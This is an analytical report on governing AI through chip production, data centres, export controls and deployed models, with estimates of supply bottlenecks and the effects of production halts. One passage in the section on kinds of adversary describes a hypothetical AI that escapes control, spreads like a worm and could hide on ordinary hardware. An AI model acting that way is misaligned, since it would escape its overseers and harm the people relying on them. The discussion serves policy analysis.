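# Targeting AI chip production and training sites versus deployed AI systems in security strategy

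## How an AI system is produced and put to use

A government that fears what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do can target either the production of such systems or the systems already in use. To target production, it can act on the factories that make AI chips, the trade in those chips, and the data centres where developers create new models. To target systems in use, it can shut down the machines they run on or cut off the people who use them. In most industries, the law mainly targets finished products, by restricting harmful ones and holding their makers liable. With AI, governments have also targeted production, most visibly since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

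Acting on production is attractive because an AI model takes much longer to make than to copy. A new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, requires scarce machinery and months of computation, but the finished model is a file that can be copied in hours. How much a government gains by acting on production depends on which stage it targets and whom it wants to stop.

### From chipmaking tools to running copies

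Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and because its chip supply has drawn unusual scrutiny. In its *Kimi K3* announcement, Moonshot reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and acknowledges that it trailed the two strongest proprietary models of that summer. Moonshot has since put a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own service and promised to publish that model too by 4 November (quoted in Willison, 2026).

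The AI supply chain starts with chipmaking tools. The hardest to replace are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A country that loses access to ASML can try to repeat that effort or use older methods, which some analysts think would produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

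Chip plants, or fabs, use these tools to turn wafers into chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A new plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, largely because clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip, are slow to construct. Unlike a chip design, which a thief may copy, a working plant can't be copied.

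The chips go into data centres, which mostly belong to large cloud companies that rent them out. Moonshot seems to have rented much of what it used. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises a report by the news outlet The Information that the company combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because neither had enough of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and that its engineers tuned the network between the separate sites. The US government says Moonshot also bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Moonshot disputes documents that show it renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Whether or not each claim is true,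 a model's developer, the owner of the chips and the state where the chips are located can be three different parties, so a government that wants to intervene has to decide which of them to pressure.

How fast an owner could replace a lost data centre depends on what is scarce at the time. In 2024 and 2025 the usual limit was electric power. By 2026 it was chips, and CNAS found that customers had already booked TSMC's most advanced production line through 2028. Buyers of large servers with Chinese-made chips reportedly wait as long as six months.

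The developer then carries out the training run, the computation that creates the model, which takes weeks or months. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a planned budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for a 688-billion-parameter model built under a South Korean government programme. Developers save their progress at intervals, so if a run is interrupted, they lose the work since the last save and any time they need to find other chips. An attacker would also have to destroy the saved copies to make them start over.

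The training run produces the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Weights cost far less to copy than to produce. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a 4-bit format for the weights, so the model's 2.8 trillion weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over three hours. Moonshot published the file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). This made Kimi K3 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Destroying every computer Moonshot uses would not remove the copies that others have downloaded.

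A model file needs chips to run, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 for a model of this size. The company reportedly relies heavily on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, to serve its own customers, and demand strained its capacity so much that it stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours of launch. The developer, a cloud company or a customer with its own servers may own a running copy. If one copy goes down, another can start wherever suitable chips are idle.

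### What training and inference cost

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and software measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce it. Developers then train the model further on narrower tasks, such as coding or following instructions. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in text and produces new tokens one at a time while its weights stay fixed.

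Both consume compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Two approximations give the scale:

- Training costs about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP.
- Generating one token costs about 2 × parameters, in FLOP.

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs the same forward pass through the model, plus a backward pass to work out the corrections. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, so the formulas count only their active parameters. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 expert blocks at a time, or 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Generating a token with it therefore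 takes about 2 × 104 billion, or 210 billion FLOP.

DeepSeek-AI, another Chinese developer, trained the larger model in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 49 billion active parameters. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, this training run comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting later training phases. That is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

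These rough figures omit the computation needed to relate each token to all those before it, which grows with the length of the text and can make up most of the total on very long inputs. DeepSeek redesigned that part of its model, and at a length of one million tokens the new model uses 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor.

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels the parameters and shows that the compute used to train a model could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For DeepSeek's model, that is about 99 trillion tokens. One person using 10,000 tokens a day would need some 27 million years to use that many, while a hundred million such people would need 99 days. Sastry and colleagues likewise note that inference across all users generally takes many times as much compute as training, while a single user can do a lot of harm or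 good with very little. An attack on data centres can therefore sharply reduce how widely a state or a company uses AI while hardly affecting one determined user. Training sites and inference sites are also hard to separate, because the chips that trained a model can serve it the next day.

### Why the argument centres on compute

The standard case for acting on production comes from the same 2024 paper. Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute together make it the easiest of these to govern.

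Computing power is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in 2023 were in the class used to train GPT-4, above 100 megawatts. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip running one user's work is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control steps that newcomers cannot quickly reproduce.

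Weights are a poorer target than compute. The paper rates compute high on all four properties, but rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. It cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which was also only information. It does rate trained models high on supply concentration, because only some tens of organisations work at the frontier. Until a developer's weights are published or stolen, the finished model sits in a few known places and a government can treat it rather like a piece of hardware.

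Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone cannot prevent the most serious harms. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so authorities will miss many of the computers involved. Harm can also spread far from where someone uses the model. For example, a pathogen design made with a model's help can be passed on without the model. Both reasons are sound, but they support acting on production before a dangerous model exists, not relying on it to deal with a model already in circulation. Sastry and colleagues also list small specialised models and steady gains in efficiency among the limits of their approach.

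The claim that AI training can be detected also needs some qualification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips. Software can distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power use reveals a large cluster, but it cannot alone show whether the cluster is training AI or, say, simulating the climate. Meters built into the chips would help, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The whole approach relies on the concentration of chipmaking, which Ansari warns may not last much longer than that.

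### Means of action and kinds of adversary

A sales ban stops a buyer from getting new chips or tools but leaves it with those it already has, so the ban's effect builds over years. Inspection lets a government see what a site is doing without removing anything. This makes agreements possible and helps the government aim other measures better, but inspection normally needs the consent of the inspected party. Ansari argues that inspectors should ask for equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear verification, because tamper-proof equipment is unattainable.

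Withdrawing access is quicker, taking effect within minutes. A cloud company closes an account, or a developer cuts a customer off from a model it runs on its own machines. This is easy to reverse, but it fails against anyone who owns both the chips and the weights. Sabotage covertly damages equipment, software or a training run, while a military strike openly destroys the plant or data centre. Both can reach an adversary who refuses every request, but they carry a risk of retaliation that the other measures mostly avoid. None of the five measures can retrieve model weights once they have spread.

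The value of targeting production or deployed systems also depends on the adversary. A rival great power trains its own frontier models at large sites that use a lot of electricity, so action against production has targets. Such a state can also retaliate, buy chips through intermediaries, steal model weights, and build its own chip industry, and pressure on its supply gives it more reason to do so.

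A criminal or terrorist group usually has no training run to stop. It uses models that others publish, that it can rent under a false name, or that it steals. Limits on production affect it only indirectly, by changing which models other people will release in a year or two. Once the group has a model, the remaining options are to find the group, deny it rented chips, or protect its likely targets. The 64-chip recommendation for Kimi K3 is a modest obstacle to a small gang, because a group can rent chips by the hour and developers routinely compress large models to run on less hardware.

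An AI out of human control is the most speculative of the three. Sastry and colleagues describe a model that pursues goals nobody gave it and spreads through networks like a computer worm. They add that the danger may be greatest inside the developer's own company, where the system is close to its own weights. Such a system counts as deployed once it is running, whether or not anyone has released it. It needs chips to keep running, so whoever controls the machines it runs on can stop it if they know which ones they are. A system the size of Kimi K3 would need clusters of dozens of linked accelerators, whose owners would have a fair chance of noticing it. A much smaller model could hide on far more ordinary hardware, and closing a chip plant would not help find it.

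## Chip production: where it is concentrated and what stopping it would do

Stopping AI chip production would sharply slow the growth of the world's computing power but would not remove any that is already installed. The size of the effect depends mostly on how long the halt lasts and how fast output would otherwise have grown.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the dies with data. A packaging plant joins the two. The factories that make the dies and the memory need lithography machines. One to three companies hold most of the world's capacity at each of these steps, though some could expand much faster than others.

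### Lithography machines and their optics

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it charges about $200 million for each. ASML (2026) estimated its capacity for the standard type at around 65 machines in 2026 and planned to add 30 percent for 2027. It had aimed for 110 a year by 2028 and is now looking for perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

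Buyers of these machines wait more than a year for delivery, according to Jacob (2026) in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. According to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026), the wait for chipmaking equipment in general is 18 months to two years, so plants are now receiving mostly what they ordered around 2025. ASML is building a second campus in the Netherlands, but the first phase won't open until 2029.

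ASML in turn depends on one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for all of its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists this dependence among the company's main risks. It states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build, and that a prolonged loss of Zeiss's production would in effect put ASML out of business. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that Zeiss was not limiting output at the time.

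A halt at ASML or Zeiss would affect chip output slowly. Chip plants would go on printing wafers with the machines they have, and output would level off rather than drop once they had installed the last deliveries and gained what they could from upgrades. An end to maintenance would affect output sooner, since ASML describes servicing as critical to keeping its machines productive.

### Logic wafers

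TSMC, the main maker of advanced logic chips, has almost no spare capacity. Its production lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that includes Nvidia's newest AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near or above 100 percent since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have already booked the whole output of a fourth Arizona plant that TSMC had not yet started building.

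TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026. In Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, gives dates for three plants: the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in the United States and 2028 in Japan. Until then, TSMC is converting older 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Converting equipment is quicker than building plants, but it leaves less capacity for customers who need 5-nanometre chips.

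The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. The rest went into phones, computers and other products. If TSMC lost part of its capacity, AI companies could outbid phone makers for what was left, so AI chip production might fall by much less than total output. CNAS cautions that there is less and less capacity to divert from other buyers, because fast-growing AI orders now strain some production lines.

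A complete halt at the wafer plants would therefore do most of its immediate damage outside AI. In the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021.

### Memory and packaging

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's computer memory. In the 1990s there were more than 20 significant producers, but repeated cycles of shortage and glut bankrupted most of them. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory dies, and a gigabyte of it uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. New memory plants are also slow to build. SK Hynix aims to start production at its first plant in Yongin, south of Seoul, in October 2027, and Samsung plans to open its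 own there in 2029. SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the shortage could last until 2030.

Packaging is the easiest step to expand. TSMC dominates it with a technique called CoWoS, which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on one base. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, an almost fivefold increase in the time it takes to build one wafer plant. Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2023. That limit has since eased, but analysts reportedly still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million because of it.

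The four AI chip designers consumed over 90 percent of both high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging in 2025. A government that wanted to stop AI chip production without disrupting phones and cars would therefore do better to target either memory or packaging than logic wafers. High-bandwidth memory would take longer to replace than packaging. But the companies that make it also supply ordinary memory, so destroying or closing a memory plant would affect far more products than restricting who may buy finished high-bandwidth memory.

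Chips would continue to leave the factories for some time wherever production stopped. Epoch AI estimates that plants make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package them about eight weeks before. If TSMC processed its last AI wafer today, new chips would keep shipping for nearly four months.

### Why chips ran short in 2026

CNAS traces the shortage to decisions that chipmakers made before most of the demand existed. During the earlier, post-pandemic shortage, customers placed duplicate orders to secure supply, manufacturers expanded to match, and the extra demand then vanished. In 2023 and 2024, as AI spending rose sharply, TSMC and the large memory makers invested less than they had in 2022. Because new plants take years to build, supply in 2026 still reflects that lower investment.

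Meanwhile, demand grew far beyond what manufacturers had expected. Five American technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. Computing power normally gets cheaper every year. The clearest sign of scarcity is that by the spring of 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

The shortage has not ended. In April, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because by October ASML was warning that it could not meet demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028. However, TSMC said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to constrain its plans. ASML has a commercial interest in telling customers that its machines are scarce, but it now requires down payments that its finance chief says are large enough to hurt anyone who cancels, and customers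 are still asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

The forecast is weakest on the demand side. Investors doubt that AI companies can keep financing purchases at this rate, and some analysts expect a lack of electric power to hold back new data centres. If spending fell, the shortage could end even if no new plants were built.

The chip shortage makes production a more effective target while it lasts, because other plants have no spare capacity to make up for one that stops.

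### What a halt would remove

Two quantities matter here: the stock of chips that owners already have, and the flow of new chips each year. Suppose the flow triples every year. If this year's output is 1, last year's was 1/3, the year before's was 1/9, and so on. Everything ever made then adds up to

1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1.5

This year's output is therefore two thirds of all the compute ever produced. Next year's output would be 3, bringing the total to 4.5. If production stopped for that year, the total would stay at 1.5. Owners would keep all the compute they already had, which is a third of what they would have had otherwise.

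The real figures are close to this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Growth may have slowed a little since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's output is 60 percent of the total stock, and a one-year halt would leave owners with 40 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had.

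No industry can keep tripling its output for long. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI argues that compute at the leading developers can't keep growing at its recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. A halt sets its targets back less if output would have levelled off anyway. The table gives the stock after a halt as a share of what it would have been without one, ignoring chips that wear out. All three columns start from the example's stock of 1.5, except that the middle one assumes growth of 2.5 times throughout.

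| Length of halt | Output would have tripled each year | Output would have grown 2.5 times a year | Output would have stayed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 years | 11% | 16% | 43% |
| 3 years | 4% | 6% | 33% |

The effect of a halt depends as much on what happens afterward as on how long it lasts. Suppose the plants stand idle for a year while chipmakers keep building new ones, and output then resumes at the level it would have reached anyway. In the tripling example, chip owners have 78 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had one year after the restart, and 93 percent after two, so most of the effect disappears within two years. If the halt also stops the industry's expansion, growth resumes from where it left off and chip owners stay a full year behind. If someone destroys the plants, as could happen in a war over Taiwan, the halt lasts at least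 as long as rebuilding takes, which puts it near the bottom of the table.

The first months of a halt would hardly be noticeable. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but if installation takes about three months, only about 16 million were running. If sales had stopped then, the running stock would still have grown by a quarter as the remaining chips were installed.

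Owners of existing chips could also still train very large models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision long common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it could have used them all for one training run, it would have repeated Grok 4's in about eight and a half days.

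The leading developers could also keep growing for a while after a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They could rent or buy more from other users, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies kept up that pace only by taking compute from other users, they would run out of chips to take over after a little more than a year. In practice they would run out sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the total and have their own uses for it. The halt would first affect universities, small companies and anyone else who can't match the price.

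### How long the installed chips would last

Chips wear out, so a long enough halt in production would also shrink the stock, though analysts disagree about how soon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5, between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. This interval reflects obsolescence rather than wear. Developers move on because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, and in a production halt there would be no newer chips to move to. Meta has already said that it will run some older data centres for longer than planned because it can't get enough new servers.

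The next table shows three illustrative cases. In the first, every chip fails after four years, which is close to the median for frontier use and so probably too pessimistic. In the second, every chip lasts six years. In the third, a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, whatever their age. The first two cases assume the stock had been tripling every year before production stopped.

| Years since production stopped | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years | 10% fail each year |
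|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | over 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 3 | 68% | 96% | 73% |
| 4 | 0% | 89% | 66% |
| 5 | 0% | 67% | 59% |

With a fixed lifetime, the stock barely shrinks at first, because two thirds of the chips are less than a year old when production stops. It then falls steeply as these newer chips wear out. Real chips would not all fail on schedule, so the actual decline would be smoother than in the first two columns. Even the gradual case leaves nearly three quarters of the stock after three years. Over that period, almost all the effect of a halt comes from new chips not being made. A government that needs to cut a rival's computing power below today's level within a year or two can't do so by stopping chip production.

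### Whether better methods would make up for missing chips

Developers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have, which is one objection to targeting chips. How much this weakens a halt depends on the halt's purpose.

If the purpose is to keep a rival behind where it would otherwise have been, better methods do little to offset a loss of chips. Those methods would also have worked on the missing chips, so a rival left with a third of its expected chips still has about a third of its expected capability to train and run models. CNAS finds that efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for compute so far, because use has grown faster than efficiency.

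If the purpose of halting chip production is to prevent a particular dangerous capability, the effect depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Suppose the feared model would take ten times as much computation as today's largest training run, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, more compute and better methods together would give developers the required factor of ten in one year. If a lasting halt held training runs at their present size, better methods alone would take about three years and four months, a delay of a little over two years. If methods improved threefold a year instead, the delay would shrink to about 15 months. Developers could shorten it further by taking over other people's chips to enlarge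 their training runs.

The rate of improvement might change during a halt, but it is hard to say in which direction. It could slow because developers need the same scarce chips to run experiments on new training methods, or speed up because people who can't buy more chips have a stronger reason to use them efficiently. One past source of efficiency gains, lowering numerical precision, is nearly exhausted. Developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, roughly doubling a chip's speed each time they halved the precision.

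Efficiency gains weaken a production halt much more for models that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. That range is too wide for planning, but even at the low end, an ability that needs a thousand chips this year might need about a hundred next year. Newer hardware explains only a small part of the fall, since chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. A halt to chip production would therefore do little to stop anyone from obtaining the abilities that models had last year.

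Running the newest models as agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, is a partial exception. This work depends more on memory and the links between chips than on arithmetic speed alone, and those are the areas where recent chips have improved most. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a year without new chips would leave owners with about 22 percent of the agent capacity they would otherwise have had, and about 38 percent of the raw compute.

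### Whether rivals would build their own plants

Rivals would have great difficulty making their own chips in the short run, which weakens the other common objection, that a halt would drive them to do so. Construction alone takes years, and an advanced plant needs EUV machines, which already have a queue of buyers. Money alone doesn't shorten this much. Musk's proposed chip plant, TeraFab, for example, has yet to produce its first chip. A rival that began building on the first day of a one-year halt would get no chips from the new plant until well after the halt ended.

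Some production would continue in the meantime if the halt did not cover every producer. Huawei, which makes its chips in China because American sales bans cut it off from TSMC, accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips made in 2025. If every other producer had stopped at the end of that year, Huawei would have added at most about 4 percent a year to the world's stock at its 2025 rate, even if its chips were as powerful as the average.

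The objection is much stronger over a decade. After a halt, or even a credible threat of one, every state that depends on foreign chips will know that its supply can stop, and the plants it builds in response will still be there when the halt ends. ASML lists competitors "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among its business risks, and warns that countries building for their own security could create more capacity than the world needs. The industry that restarted after a long halt might therefore be larger than the old one and spread over more countries, which would make a second halt harder to arrange.

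How strongly states would react also depends on how much AI compute they have when production stops. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A worldwide halt would roughly freeze those shares. States that expect to catch up would therefore give up the most under an agreement to close the plants, and they would also have the most to gain from building in secret.

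## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Export controls cut off one buyer while letting plants keep producing for others. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, with partial support from the Netherlands and Japan. This is the longest-running attempt to restrict AI production without force. The controls have probably kept China's share of the world's AI compute well below what it would have been if Chinese companies could have bought freely. How much they have slowed Chinese AI is harder to estimate, because the US and Chinese governments kept changing what companies could trade and a good deal of restricted hardware still reached China.

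### How the rules work

To ship a listed product, a company applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS can refuse the application, approve it or attach conditions. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers of advanced chips needed a licence to supply about 40 countries until November 2026, and to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that sellers may not supply without a licence. End-use controls depend on what the buyer plans to do with the product.

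The American rules for chipmaking tools also reach products made outside the United States. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes the rules two years after they began. The Entity List and end-use controls covered American tools and any foreign tool with more than 25 percent American content, and Americans could not service restricted equipment. The Netherlands and Japan had roughly matched the American limits on which tools could go to China at all, but not the limits on particular companies and plants, so a Chinese plant on the American list could still buy some advanced Dutch or Japanese tools.

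Banning chip sales works faster than banning tool sales. Suppose a country imports four fifths of its new AI chips and makes the rest. A complete ban on chip sales removes four fifths of its new supply at once, which limits the stock it can build up. A ban on tools changes little in the first year, but it limits domestic chip production for as long as it lasts. Either ban is much weaker alone, because the country can replace the banned source of chips with the other. Smuggling matters more for tools, because a chip is out of date in about four years, while a lithography machine makes chips for as long as someone can maintain it.

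The controls on chipmaking tools had serious gaps. SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced logic chips, had a plant on the Entity List and an unlisted plant next to it, with an overhead track carrying wafers between them. The unlisted plant could import most advanced tools by stating that it made older kinds of chips. Huawei built a network of plants through companies not on the list. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In 2023 BIS changed how it measured memory circuits, which put the existing product of the memory maker CXMT just within the permitted limit.

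Chinese companies also bought tools early because they expected tighter rules, and American toolmakers had some of their best years. Patel and colleagues still judged that the controls had slowed China. They estimated that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC, with a reportedly low share of working chips per wafer. They suggested treating all Chinese plants as one buyer and applying the controls to any tool with American content, however little. They estimated that this could leave existing Chinese plants barely usable within six months, but with serious diplomatic harm to the United States.

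### The H20 and H200 reversals

The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, stayed within the export limits because they mainly restrict arithmetic speed. Running a model depends heavily on memory, so the chip was still very useful for inference. The second Trump administration blocked H20 sales, then allowed them again in mid-2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials promptly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

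In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip but still roughly 18 months behind the company's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use or take production capacity from those customers. An outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

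Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The buyers had held off, following guidance from Beijing. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips and worried that chips routed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland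 China.

In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping them that month without giving a reason. It had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That is only $4,000 per chip if divided among 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200, so either the Hong Kong count is too high or Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales.

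If Beijing had accepted the 880,000 H200s approved under the licences, China's stock of AI compute would have grown by more than 40 percent. China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022, about 10 percent, would be about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. In 2026 China's import policy kept out more computing power than American refusals to license the H200 did.

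The United States and China have also bargained over the rules. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which would have closed part of the gap that Huawei used. Within weeks it suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending limits on rare earth exports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension to the same truce.

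### The rules in force in December 2026

The table gives the main rules as of 5 December 2026.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China | The United States bans sales |
| H200 and similar chips to China | BIS judges each application; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Sellers need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company |
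| Foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Chip suppliers and data centres need a licence above a size threshold |
| Chipmaking tools to China | The United States bars the most advanced and restricts others by company and use |
| Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List | Rule suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Model weights | The United States has withdrawn its export category for them |

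The rules on data centres and on the five added countries are new. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals by companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the United States never enforced and that also covered some model weights.

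The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS scores a chip by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and 750 H100s reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would need just over a year to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V4. Chinese customers can therefore still rent enough chips in one place for experiments or a modest service, but not for frontier training. They could also rent smaller amounts at many unconnected data centres, which would work better for inference than for training because training needs closely linked chips.

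The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because nothing crosses a border to the customer. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority to regulate such rentals, which suggests it thought it didn't already have that authority.

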